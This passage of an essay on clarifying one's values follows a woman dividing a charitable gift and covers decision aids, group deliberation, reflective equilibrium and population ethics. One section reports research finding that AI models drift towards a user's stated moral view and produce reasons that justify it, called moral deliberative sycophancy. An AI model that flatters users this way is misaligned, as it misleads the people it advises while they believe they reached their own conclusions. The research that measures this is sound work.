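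Thinking can also produce clarity by changing how much each consideration seems to count. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon showed this in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999). Participants first rated how much they agreed with general statements, without knowing what the statements were for. They then read a legal case in which a software company sued an investor who had posted a damaging message about it on an online bulletin board. The case depended on several separate questions, such as whether the message had caused the company's collapse and whether such a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. After deciding who should win, the participants rated the arguments again.

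At the start, people's views on one of these questions did little to predict their views on the others. By the end, people who found for the investor tended to favour the investor's side on every question, and people who found for the company tended to favour the company's. Facts about bulletin boards have no bearing on what caused the collapse, so there was no good reason for these opinions to move together. Holyoak and Simon's explanation is that the arguments push a person towards a verdict, and the emerging verdict in turn makes the arguments on its side look stronger, until the person's views all fit together.

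In a later study of the same case, Simon and colleagues found that the shift had begun in people they had told to put off deciding. It was therefore part of how people reached a verdict, and not only a way of rationalising one, which some researchers suspect even trained philosophers of doing.

These participants did well on several of the measures of clarity described earlier, since their opinions became more consistent and settled the case more firmly. But they split into two camps, each with a consistent set of views, even though they had all read the same documents. Reflection would look like this from the inside if a person's values were under-defined in Gloor's second sense, where a different answer stands out in each run of reflection. A small early leaning, perhaps from something as trivial as which argument they found most vivid, could grow into a whole outlook. The experiment doesn't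 prove that this happened, because nobody went through the case twice from the same starting point. The two camps might have differed from the beginning in ways that the first ratings didn't measure.

### From posters to values

Participants in these experiments reflected for only minutes, and little was at stake, so the results cannot show what ten years of reflection does to a person. They can show what is possible, for example that people can feel just as sure after their preferences have shifted for poor reasons. Whether the same things happen over years depends on several differences between posters and values.

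Questions about values are partly analytic in McMackin and Slovic's sense. When Nora asks why distance in years should matter if distance in miles does not, she is checking whether two of her principles are consistent, and explicit reasoning suits that task. It may be less suited to judging how much her father's nurses mean to her. If Wilson is right, listing reasons should favour considerations that are easy to put into words, such as numbers. It is easier to write "it saves more lives" than to explain what it is worth to die among people who know your name. Nora's list may therefore push her towards the charities with the large numbers, whether or not she would be content with that choice a year later. This is a prediction from Wilson's mechanism, and the experiments on jam and posters did not test it.

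Being content later is also a worse standard for values than for posters. If a woman's old taste in pictures returns, she chose the wrong picture. But if a man reasons his way out of a racial prejudice and the old feeling returns a month later, hardly anyone would conclude that his reasoning had misled him. Wilson and colleagues make a similar point, citing prejudice as a reaction that would be good to change even temporarily. For a moral realist, the return of an old feeling is little evidence of whether it was right. On Gloor's view, it may be some evidence of what a person would value on reflection, although the feeling could have returned as easily from habit as from conviction.

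More time might remove the problem, because people who reflect for years come to know the subject, and knowledge seemed to protect people in Wilson's studies. But Tesser's work suggests that knowledge also brings a danger. In a 1977 study with Christopher Leone, thinking made men's opinions of football tackles more extreme than women's, and women's opinions of fashions more extreme than men's, probably because each group had more developed ideas about that subject. A beginner in ethics may thus be swayed by whichever reason comes to mind first, while someone with years of practice can fit almost any new thought into a well-organised outlook. If so, experienced people would change their minds less and feel surer, and some would be wrong to take this as a sign of progress.

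Repeating the exercise does not seem to help. Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. This does not suggest that the effect wears off with practice, but it is weak evidence about long reflection, because four short sessions are much less than a year of reading and argument.

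Years of reflection might even hide the problem. On Wilson's account, the old attitude returns because people stop listing reasons. Someone who keeps thinking about her values, and perhaps discusses them every week with friends who share them, never stops, so her new values could stay stable for decades because she keeps rehearsing the case for them. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), by Simon, Holyoak and colleagues, reports a similar effect on a small scale. People's preferences shifted to fit a choice, but the shifts were short-lived. However, these people had no reason to go on defending the choice.

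One way for Nora to find out is to put the question and her notes aside for a month, then divide the $50,000 again before rereading them. If her answer is much the same, it probably doesn't depend on constant rehearsal. If it has slipped back, she will know that her conclusion depends on having the arguments in front of her. She would still have to decide whether to trust the arguments or the old feeling more.

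Coherence shifts show up differently, and she can look for them if she keeps records. Before she starts, she could write down six separate considerations and rate how strongly each one counts for or against each cause. Suppose that a year later she favours the pandemic group and finds that all six ratings have moved in its favour. If the considerations were unrelated, and each rating was equally likely to move either way, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time. She may have learned one thing that bears on all of them. If she can't say what it was, she has probably been adjusting her ratings to fit her conclusion as well as basing her conclusion on them.

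## Reflecting with exercises, other people or AI systems

Someone who reflects alone decides which considerations to think about, in what order, and when to stop. The experiments on listing reasons suggest that these choices can affect their conclusions without their noticing. A worksheet, other people or an AI system can raise considerations that the person would have missed. But the design of the worksheet, or the answers the person gets to their questions, also influences what they conclude.

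### How a values exercise works

Medicine has the best-tested exercises, because many treatment choices depend on what the patient cares about. For example, two treatments for early lung cancer may offer about the same chance of survival, while one has worse side effects and the other leaves more doubt about whether the cancer is gone. For such choices, researchers and hospitals produce decision aids, which are booklets or websites that set out the options and the evidence on their benefits and harms, and help patients work out what matters to them. Researchers call this last part values clarification. It is implicit if the aid only describes the outcomes well enough for patients to imagine them, and explicit if patients have to do something, such as fill in a worksheet.

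In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) compared two explicit exercises. They asked 282 people who had had other cancers to imagine having early lung cancer and choosing between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy. Everyone read the same information. One group then ranked six features of the treatments by importance.

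A second group saw twelve pairs of unnamed treatments and marked on a nine-point scale which they preferred and how strongly. For example, they might compare a treatment with severe side effects and a high certainty of success with one that had almost no side effects and a low certainty of success. The software used each person's earlier answers to choose pairs they would find nearly equal. It then estimated how much weight the person gave each feature and showed them the result. A third group did no exercise before answering the researchers' questions.

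People who compare options in pairs judge each option as a whole and don't have to say why they prefer one. If Wilson is right that listing reasons favours whatever is easy to put into words, comparing pairs should distort preferences less than listing pros and cons.

Another method, multicriteria decision analysis, asks people for their weights directly and then calculates which option fits them best. Nora could do this on paper. She might divide 100 points among three things she cares about and score each cause from 0 to 10 on each of them:

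| | Gratitude (30 points) | Lives saved (50 points) | Confidence that the gift works (20 points) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice | 9 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Bed nets | 0 | 8 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Pandemic group | 0 | 10 | 1 | 5.2 |

The nets come out ahead. But if she moves five points from lives saved to gratitude, the hospice wins by 5.85 to 5.4. Nora probably can't say whether gratitude deserves 30 points or 35, so her values do not settle the choice, which is useful for her to know. The table helps less with her hardest question, whether people who do not exist yet count, because she already assumed they do when she gave the pandemic group 10 for lives saved.

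### What the trials found

Most trials of these exercises use the decisional conflict scale, a questionnaire of 16 statements about a decision. Patients answer each from 0 for "strongly agree" to 4 for "strongly disagree". Three of the statements form a subscale for feeling unclear about one's values. They concern whether the person is clear about which benefits matter most, which risks and side effects matter most, and whether the benefits or the risks matter more. O'Connor's *User Manual* (1993) gives the scoring:

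unclear-values score = (sum of the three answers ÷ 3) × 25

A patient who agrees with two of the statements and is neutral about the third scores (1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 3 × 25, or about 33 out of 100. The whole questionnaire is also scored from 0 to 100. The manual associates total scores below 25 with going ahead with a decision, and total scores above 37.5 with delaying or feeling unsure about carrying it out.

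Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 209 trials with 107,698 participants in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). In the 55 trials that measured how unclear patients felt about their values, decision aids lowered the score by 7.9 points compared with usual care. The score is based on how far patients agree with three statements, and the average effect is about the same as each patient moving from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" on one of them, which is worth 8.3 points. Patients who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, although the evidence for this is less certain. They regretted their decisions about as much as other patients did.

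These trials tested whole decision aids, which consist largely of information, so they do not show how much the exercises contribute. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed trials of 43 explicit methods to isolate the effect of the exercises. Compared with an implicit method or none, the exercises reduced the share of people who chose against their stated values by 4 percentage points. They also reduced decisional conflict by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. Much of a decision aid's benefit may therefore come from the facts in it, though the two reviews used different measures and their results are not directly comparable.

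The questionnaire records how clear people feel, and people can feel clearer without choosing more in line with their values. In some of the trials that Witteman and colleagues reviewed, adults imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations. Rating scales and lists of pros and cons made the participants feel less conflicted, but their choices matched their stated values no better than before.

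The lung cancer experiment found the reverse. Felt clarity averaged 81 out of 100 among people who compared pairs and 82 among those who did no exercise, a difference well within chance. But the odds of preferring the treatment that fitted their most important value were about 2.4 times as high among those who compared pairs. Yılmaz and colleagues added this rough measure after collecting the data. They inferred people's values from the pairs in one group and from rankings in the others, which may explain part of the difference.

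Participants in all three groups already felt very clear about their values, which left little room for improvement. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that some participants felt they knew what mattered to them merely because they had read about the options. Witteman and colleagues warn researchers not to use the unclear-values subscale to measure whether choices match values. A good score also doesn't show that a patient would give the same answers next month, or would have found the same values with a different exercise.

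Some evidence suggests that what people say matters most to them depends on which exercise they do. Five studies in the 2021 review compared exercises directly, and people's priorities differed between exercises. In a trial with men considering a test for prostate cancer, making a series of choices slightly reduced the share who named the risk of dying as most important, while rating and ranking increased the importance they gave it. In two trials on bowel cancer screening, exercises changed which feature of a test people considered most important but not how clear they felt about their values.

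Multicriteria decision analysis did best at matching choices to stated values. Witteman and colleagues point out that this may be because it shows people which option fits the values they entered. If Nora follows her table, her choice will match her weights even if the weights are wrong. The analysis would at least reveal the inconsistency if she said she cared mostly about lives saved and then chose the hospice.

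Exercises may also make some people less clear about their values. In the lung cancer experiment, people who were less comfortable with numbers felt clearer after comparing pairs than after no exercise, but people who were more comfortable with numbers felt less clear. The ranking exercise seemed to help older participants and make younger ones less clear. These differences were small and need to be replicated, but someone who already has a good enough sense of what matters to them may gain little by breaking it into parts.

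### Discussion with other people

Talking with a person is more flexible than an exercise, because either person can raise something the exercise leaves out. But open discussion did not do especially well in the medical trials. In one trial of 99 people with advanced cancer, it improved communication about their care but did not reduce decisional conflict, and it increased distress. People can be distressed without being confused, and some of these patients may have needed to face something upsetting.

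The most careful tests of group discussion have been deliberative polls. The organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups, whose moderators try not to steer them, and question experts who disagree. At the end they answer the interview questions again. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used nine of these polls to study how discussion affects the structure of a group's preferences.

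They looked at whether preferences became more single-peaked. A group's preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Nora's three causes could be arranged by how distant the people they help are, with the hospice first, bed nets in the middle and the pandemic group last. Someone whose favourite is the hospice must then put nets second, while someone whose favourite is nets can rank the other two either way. Only the two rankings that put nets last do not fit the line.

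It matters because majority votes can otherwise go round in a circle. Suppose Nora, her brother and her sister have to give the $50,000 together:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Hospice | Nets | Pandemic group |
| Brother | Nets | Pandemic group | Hospice |
| Sister | Pandemic group | Hospice | Nets |

Two of the three prefer the hospice to nets, two prefer nets to the pandemic group, and two prefer the pandemic group to the hospice, so whichever cause they pick, a majority would prefer another. Only the sister's ranking does not fit the line. If she came to see the choice as one about distance and moved nets up to second place, nets would beat both other causes, even though each sibling would still have a different favourite.

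List and colleagues measured how close a group was to being single-peaked by finding the largest share of its members whose rankings fitted the same line. For the siblings, this share is two thirds at first and 1 after the sister changes her ranking. Across 13 issues, the share rose by 0.10 on average during the polls. The rise was 0.14 on seven issues that had received little public attention, such as how Texas utilities should supply electricity. The share did not rise, on average, on three prominent issues: the British monarchy, Australia's vote on becoming a republic, and the future of New Haven's airport. Many people had probably sorted out their views on those already.

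Agreement on the best option rose on only 4 of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. But the participants seem to have reached a shared view of what they disagreed about. In the energy polls, for instance, people could learn that coal was cheap and dirty, wind clean and expensive, and gas somewhere in between, and then argue about how much extra to pay for clean power. By the end of the weekend, the discussions had also changed which option could beat every other in a majority vote on eight of the issues.

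These figures describe groups, so they do not show that any individual became clearer. A single person's ranking always fits some line. Participants might also have copied the rankings of politicians they liked, which would make the group look more orderly without much reflection. List and colleagues found the share rose by 0.15 among participants who knew more about the issue at the end and by 0.05 among those who knew less. This suggests learning played a part, but those who knew more may have differed from the rest in other ways. *Deliberation Challenges Received Wisdom*, a summary of a 2021 paper by Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy, reports that deliberation does not always improve a group's preferences.

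Most of the questions also concerned policies, which are partly means to an end. The questions closest to values, in three of the Texas polls, asked people to rank broad goals such as low cost, a clean environment and a reliable supply. On these the share rose by 0.12 on average, so discussion may affect people's values in much the same way as their views on policies.

But a shared line can leave out something that matters. When Nora's family arranges the causes by distance, the line no longer shows her gratitude to the nurses. If the sister had put nets last because she distrusts large charities, it wouldn't show that either.

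Groups can also produce clarity through social pressure. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues discuss the fears that members of a group become more alike, that they move towards the nearer extreme, or that some members' views dominate. Any of these could leave Nora feeling surer. She could partly check for this by discussing the question with two groups that don't know each other. If one discussion convinced her of the pandemic group and the other of the hospice, her certainty would have come more from the groups than from her values.

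### AI systems as partners in reflection

AI systems are patient, widely read and available at any time, and people already use them for personal advice. They are also easier to test than human advisers, because a researcher can repeat a conversation from the same starting point and change one detail. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, did this in 48,000 simulated conversations with four models: GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

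The researchers started from 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. Half were everyday problems and half were problems an AI system might face when acting on its own. In each conversation, a scripted user described the dilemma, gave one reason for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. The researchers varied the order of the two reasons and whether they came in one message or two. In some conversations the user first said which way they leaned. Some included a remark about the weather, and others a new fact that bore on the decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the four models in the test, then rated every final answer, including its own, from −1 for "definitely do not do it" to 1 for "definitely do it". On a sample of answers, it gave exactly the same rating as human raters 86% of the time.

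| What changed in the conversation | What happened to the final judgment |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant remark | No model changed its judgment noticeably |
| A relevant new fact | Judgments moved in the right direction, by up to 0.66 points on average for everyday dilemmas |
| The user's stated view | GPT and both Gemini models moved towards the user by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average; Claude did not move significantly |
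| The order of the two reasons | The recommendation reversed in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model |
| One message or two | The recommendation reversed in 10 to 24% of cases, depending on the model |

None of the four models passed every test. When the two reasons came in separate messages, all of them gave more weight to whichever came last. When both came in one message, their order had no significant effect on the average judgment.

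Tennant and colleagues compare these reversals to a calculator that makes 3 + 1 equal 4 but 1 + 3 equal 5. The comparison is a little harsh, because the dilemmas were close by design and a small shift could tip a recommendation. People also waver on close questions, as they did in the kidney studies. Models' answers can vary slightly even when nothing has changed, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the conversations to measure this. But chance variation would not consistently favour the most recent reason. Nora's question is also close, so the order in which she mentions the hospice and the pandemic group might well affect the advice she gets.

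The effect of the user's view was small on average, at most 6.5% of the scale, but in single cases it reached 75%. An adviser may also be right to consider that view, because when a friend asks what to do about her own values, her leaning is evidence of what they are. The more serious problem is that the models' reasons changed too. After hearing the user's view, models were more likely to use language that justified it, especially the models that moved most towards users. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. Someone with a slight leaning could then receive well-written reasons for it, feel surer, state it more firmly, and receive more reasons. The conversations had at most five exchanges, too few to show whether this builds up over months.

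A model that ignores the user's view is not necessarily a better partner. In the dilemmas about AI systems, Claude's answers barely changed when it was given new facts that favoured acting, although they did change in response to facts against acting. That might reflect sensible caution or a fixed preference. We cannot distinguish a wise adviser from a stubborn one by testing for consistency, because an adviser that always brings people to its own view would pass. Such an adviser could leave thousands of users with the same values, each believing they had found their own.

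*MoReBench* (2025), the source of the dilemmas in that study, tests the reasoning itself. Moral philosophers and others with similar expertise wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, such as naming someone the decision would affect or explaining how two duties bear on each other. A model used these criteria to grade the reasoning that 14 models from 2025 produced before answering. On average, they met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations, and 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. Nora most needs help with weighing, since by the end of her month she has plenty of considerations and no way to compare them.

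When asked to reason within a given moral theory, the models also did better with some theories than others. They scored about 65% on utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, and on Kant's ethics of duty, but 58% on Aristotle's ethics of character. A person drawn to the hospice by gratitude and loyalty may therefore get a weaker account of her own position than of its rivals. Scores were almost unrelated to the models' results in mathematics or coding, so newer models that are much better at those subjects may not be much better at moral reasoning.

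Models also tend to mix moral theories as they reason. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models work through moral questions in four steps. The theory that best described a step differed from the previous step's 55 to 58% of the time. This isn't necessarily a fault, since models in a related experiment agreed with the accepted answers 61% of the time when they could mix theories and 53% when they had to use only one. But a reader can easily miss a change of theory. Nora might read an argument that starts from what she owes the nurses and ends by counting lives, without noticing the step where gratitude dropped out of the reasoning.

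All of these studies tested models, not the people who talk to them. A user might see through flattering reasons, or might be swayed more than the model was. A good trial of AI-guided reflection would randomly assign people to think a question over with a model, with a worksheet or alone. It would compare how clear they felt straight afterwards and what they answered a month later. It would also use several models, to see whether people's values depended on which one they got. We can also ask whether the results of any imagined procedure with a perfect AI adviser would depend on which adviser it used.

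### Choosing help and noticing when it supplies the answer

If Nora is unclear because she lacks facts, she needs good information more than an exercise. If she knows what matters to her but not how much, comparing pairs is a reasonable start. She could invent a dozen pairs of gifts that differ in whom they help, how many people they help and how likely they are to work, then pick one from each pair without giving reasons. Next, she should divide 100 points among the same features. If both methods put the same feature first, that result probably doesn't depend on the method. If they don't, she shouldn't trust either ranking much.

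Discussion is more promising when she cannot say what the disagreement is about. The polls suggest that discussion helps most with questions people have not thought much about, so her first conversation with her brother may help more than her tenth. She should write down her own view before talking to people who disagree with one another, so that she can see afterwards how her view changed and whose view it moved towards.

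An AI system is probably most useful for finding considerations and objections that she has missed, though it will miss some as well. It makes sense to give it all the considerations in one message, since the order mattered less that way, and to ask for the arguments for each option before asking for a recommendation. She can also test it with little effort. She could say in one new conversation that she leans towards the hospice and in another that she leans towards the pandemic group, keeping everything else the same. If it agrees with her both times, it is repeating her own view with better arguments. If it recommends the same cause both times, she should try a model from another company, because the recommendation may reflect that model's leanings rather than her values.

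Whichever helper she uses, she can ask which of her judgments changed. If she learned that the hospice already has enough money for the year, she can point to that fact. If she now gives lives saved 70 points instead of 50, she can ask whether she accepts that weight in other decisions, such as how much to spend on her own family. If she can say only that the argument was good or that everyone in the room agreed, she has adopted a conclusion but not yet made it her own. If several fair helpers lead her to different answers that she could accept, her values may not settle this question. In that case, another helper could give her an answer only by choosing for her.

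## Making principles and judgments fit each other

Nora could gather every consideration relevant to her gift and still not know how they fit together. Moral philosophers have a standard method for this. They list what they think is right in particular cases, look for general principles that would explain those judgments, and revise either the judgments or the principles wherever they conflict. Someone who has nothing left to revise is in reflective equilibrium.

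Nelson Goodman proposed the method in the 1950s to justify rules of inference. John Rawls named it reflective equilibrium and applied it to ethics, where it is now the dominant method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. The method is explicit enough that philosophers have simulated it on a computer, which lets them rerun a reflection from the same starting point.

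### How the procedure works

Nora begins by listing her judgments. Rawls wanted people to use only considered judgments, which they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. That would rule out whatever Nora felt on the night her father died. Rawls also suggested leaving out judgments people make hesitantly, which is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right convictions who feels a faint pull towards equality. If they discard the judgments they are unsure of, they lose the one that might have changed their mind.

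Suppose Nora keeps three judgments: a dying man in her town matters no more than a dying child in Malawi, people not yet born count for something, and she should give the hospice some of the money. She then tries the principle "give where the money does the most good". It fits the first two judgments but probably not the gift to the hospice. She could drop the gift or change the principle to "repay kindness first, then give where the money does the most good".

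The new principle fits her whole list, so she tests it on a new case, in which the nurses were just as kind but the hospice was rich. She thinks she wouldn't owe it money then. Perhaps kindness is a reason to give thanks, and only the hospice's need is a reason to give money. She changes the principle again and keeps testing it until a round of testing changes nothing.

So far, this is narrow reflective equilibrium, in which people mostly make their existing views more consistent. Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred a wide version, in which Nora would also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from outside ethics. For example, Peter Singer argues that some moral reactions are emotional responses that evolved for circumstances that no longer exist. If Nora came to believe this about her concern for people nearby, she might give that concern less weight. Daniels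 adds that an outside theory helps only if it has independent support. If Nora believed that gratitude is the basis of all morality only because this would justify her gift to the hospice, her belief would not strengthen the case for the gift.

Nobody can consider every principle and argument, so people can only approximate the wide version. Some never reach equilibrium. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, for example, ended his main work with a conflict he could not resolve. A person who does reach equilibrium has consistent views and principles that settle more of her choices. But the participants who judged the software lawsuit also ended up with consistent views, without noticing what they had adjusted. Nora, unlike them, chooses each revision and can write it down. She still can't tell whether she would reach the same equilibrium if she started again, and Rawls conceded that the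 course of a person's reflection might affect where it ends.

### Three judgments about adding people

Sometimes a person finds that judgments she is confident in cannot all be true. The best-known case is the mere addition paradox, which Derek Parfit published in 1984. It concerns the question that stopped Nora, whether it is good to bring happy people into existence, and it compares three possible worlds. In the invented numbers used here, a welfare of 100 means an excellent life, 10 means a modest life still worth living, and anything below 0 means a life worse than not existing.

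| World | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 people at 100 and 1,000 people at 10 | 110,000 | 55 |
| B | 2,000 people at 60 | 120,000 | 60 |

A+ does not seem worse than A. The original thousand people are as well off as before, and the extra thousand are glad to be alive. Adding them creates inequality but harms nobody.

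B seems better than A+ because it has more welfare in total and on average, and everyone has an equal share. The better-off half lose 40 each but remain well off, and the worse-off half gain 50 each.

Yet B seems worse than A. Everyone in A has a much better life than anyone in B, and having twice as many people does not seem to make up for that.

These judgments contradict one another if "better than" is transitive, meaning that whenever X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A must be better than A+. But that means A+ is worse than A, which Nora has just denied. She has to give something up:

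| Claim to give up | A view that rejects it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A+ is not worse than A | Rank worlds by average welfare | Adding 100 people in misery at −50 to A would be better than adding 1,000 people at 10, because the average would fall to 86 instead of 55 |
| A+ is not worse than A | Count every life below, say, 20 as a loss | Someone who is glad to be alive makes the world worse by existing |
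| B is better than A+ | Give the very best lives special importance | A change that raises the total, the average and equality is no improvement |
| B is worse than A | Rank worlds by total welfare | The same reasoning leads to enormous populations with lives barely worth living |
| "Better than" is transitive | Allow rankings to go round in circles | Knowing that A beats B and B beats A+ no longer tells her how A compares with A+ |

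A welfare of 60 is still a good life, but Nora can repeat the two steps. Each time, she adds as many people as there already are, at a tenth of their welfare, and then evens everyone out at slightly above the new average. After ten rounds, she has 1,024,000 people at a welfare of about 0.6. If worlds are ranked by their total welfare, each is better than the one before, and the last is better than A. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. His original version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), starts from at least ten billion people with very good lives.

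The encyclopedia article *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) mentions more unusual ways out, such as giving less weight to the welfare of future people or denying that any life has positive welfare. But someone who gives future people less weight must care less about a child's pain merely because it comes later, which Nora has found hard to defend. And if no life has positive welfare, an empty world would be at least as good as A.

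Some of these worlds might also be impossible to rank against each other. A+ might be neither better nor worse than A, and not exactly as good either. B would then not have to be better than A, and Nora would no longer be forced, step by step, to prefer a huge population. But if A is not better than B either, she has still given up the judgment that B is worse, and she has no guidance on which to choose.

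Nora will probably feel less clear after working through this, but she now knows that either at least one of the three judgments is wrong or she has to give up transitivity. As with Ben's rule, the conflict may matter only in unusual cases, since she can still choose between two malaria charities despite the paradox.

She and her brother might also both reach equilibrium by giving up different judgments. Rocché points out in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction* that philosophers do not even agree about what would count as solving the paradox. It is easy to see why Gloor thinks people's values are under-defined here, since a person could settle on any of several consistent positions, each of which requires rejecting something that seemed obvious.

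### What the impossibility theorems add

Philosophers and economists have proved that no theory can save all the judgments in certain sets, so even a cleverer theory might not save all of Nora's. Yew-Kwang Ng proved an early result of this kind in 1989. Spears and Budolfson explain in *Repugnant conclusions* that any plausible ranking of populations must either imply the Repugnant Conclusion or break one of two conditions. The first is that adding good lives does not make things worse. The second is that if two populations are the same size, and one has both higher average wellbeing and more equality, that one is better. These conditions are general versions of what Nora thought about A+ and B.

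Gustaf Arrhenius has proved stronger results. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) shows that any theory that ranks populations by welfare alone and satisfies three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. This includes theories nobody has thought of yet, so looking for a new one will not help.

People can escape Ng's result by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, and some philosophers accept it. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) therefore gives a theorem that replaces the requirement to reject that conclusion with a weaker condition, which more people should find convincing.

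The conditions in these theorems are often very modest. All six theorems in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* use Egalitarian Dominance, the condition that if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, then the first is better. Another condition rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large population of people with excellent lives is worse than some population of people in terrible suffering and a vast number of others whose lives are barely worth living. Even someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion may reject this claim.

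People can reject some of the theorems' assumptions, such as the assumption that a limited number of slight steps can lead from any level of welfare to any other. Someone could deny this and hold that no number of modest lives outweighs enough excellent ones. But then no gradual decline could turn a wonderful life into a barely tolerable one, which anyone who has watched a slow illness will find hard to believe.

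Others never accepted the conditions. Knutsson thinks that population ethics has satisfactory answers and that people mostly disagree because they start with different judgments. For example, some people think one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering, and insist that a satisfactory theory must allow this. Someone who rejects that claim has fewer requirements to reconcile.

The theorems prove that Nora can't reach reflective equilibrium about future people while keeping all the conditions, however long she thinks. She may still reach it by giving up a condition, and reflection could help her decide which one she cares about least. But no theory can satisfy all of them, so she would wait in vain if she postponed her gift until someone found one.

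### A formal model of the process

The theorems show that some conflicts force a person to revise her judgments, but not which revisions she will make. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a computer model that makes these choices by fixed rules. It represents a topic as a list of statements and a set of arguments that connect them. At any moment, an imagined person accepts some of the statements as judgments and some as principles. The model scores this combination:

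score = (weight × account) + (weight × systematicity) + (weight × faithfulness)

Account measures how closely the principles match the judgments. It falls if a judgment contradicts the principles or does not follow from them, or if the principles imply something the person does not accept. Systematicity is high when a few principles have many implications. Faithfulness falls when the person drops or denies judgments she started with, but not when she adds new ones. Each of the three measures has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

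The person then alternates between choosing the principles that give the highest score with her judgments held fixed and choosing the judgments that give the highest score with her principles held fixed. She stops when neither step changes anything. The process always ends because the score never falls and the number of combinations is finite.

One of Beisbart and colleagues' examples uses letters instead of real statements, but Nora's problem can have the same structure. Suppose she starts with the five judgments in the table and considers two principles. Putting her ties first would imply that she owes the nurses something, that the hospice should get some of the money, that she should not keep it, and that a stranger's need counts for less than a friend's. Saving the most lives would also imply that she should not keep the money, but it would imply that a stranger's need counts as much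 as a friend's, that people not yet born count, and that the hospice should get nothing.

| Statement | At the start | If she ends with ties | If she ends with lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| I should put the people I have ties to first | No view | Accepts | Rejects |
| I should give only where the money saves the most lives | No view | Rejects | Accepts |
| I owe the nurses something | Accepts | Accepts | No view |
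| The hospice should get some of the money | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| I should not keep the money | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| A stranger's need counts as much as a friend's | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| People not yet born count | Accepts | No view | Accepts |

In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, with weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, Nora would first adopt two principles: save the most lives, and repay the nurses. She would then give up the hospice gift because it contradicts the first principle. Next, she would stop treating her debt to the nurses as a principle, because one principle is simpler than two. Finally, she would drop the debt as a judgment too, because it would no longer follow from anything she accepts.

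At the first step, Nora could instead have chosen to put her ties first and count people not yet born. Both choices have the same score, so the program picks one at random, and she could end up with either outlook. Both outlooks are consistent and score equally well, and she would have no reason to suspect that the other was available. The example is symmetrical by design, so it does not show how often this happens, but it is a clear case of a person's values depending on a random choice.

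She gives up the judgment that she owes the nurses a debt because it does not fit a simple theory, not because she finds a reason to think she owes them nothing. If she had given more weight to faithfulness, she might have kept it. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself should fix the weights, whether they should depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose them.

*Value systematization*, an essay mostly about how the values of AI systems might change, describes the same trade-off in people. It treats utilitarianism as the clearest example of what happens when people care much more about simplicity than about keeping their existing values. Utilitarians start with much the same intuitions as anyone else but end up caring mainly about total welfare and accepting some unwelcome conclusions. The essay also observes that people rarely feel the need to systematise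 their taste in food. Nora could likewise leave part of her giving unsystematised, although she would then have no rule for when gratitude and saving lives conflict.

### Whether different starting points lead to the same place

One example cannot show how often people who reflect in this way would agree. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) ran the model on 13,000 random topics. Each topic had seven statements, five to eight arguments and two random sets of starting judgments, giving 26,000 starting points. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

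Freivogel counted only full equilibria, in which the score is as high as possible and the principles imply all of the person's judgments and nothing else. About 52% of starting points led to at least one such equilibrium.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did a starting point always lead to the same equilibrium? | Yes, for 77% of those that led to any |
| Did two starting points on the same topic lead to the same equilibrium? | Yes, for 27% of pairs in which each led to exactly one |
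| Could two people combine their judgments without contradiction? | 7% of pairs could at the start and 31% at the end |
| How similar were their judgments, from 0 to 1? | 0.46 on average at the start and 0.57 at the end |

Reflection in the model therefore brings people somewhat closer together, but most pairs still end up with different views. Part of the improvement in the third row occurs only because people in full equilibrium have removed the contradictions in their own judgments. Freivogel counts two sets of judgments as incompatible if either one contradicts itself, as random starting judgments often do.

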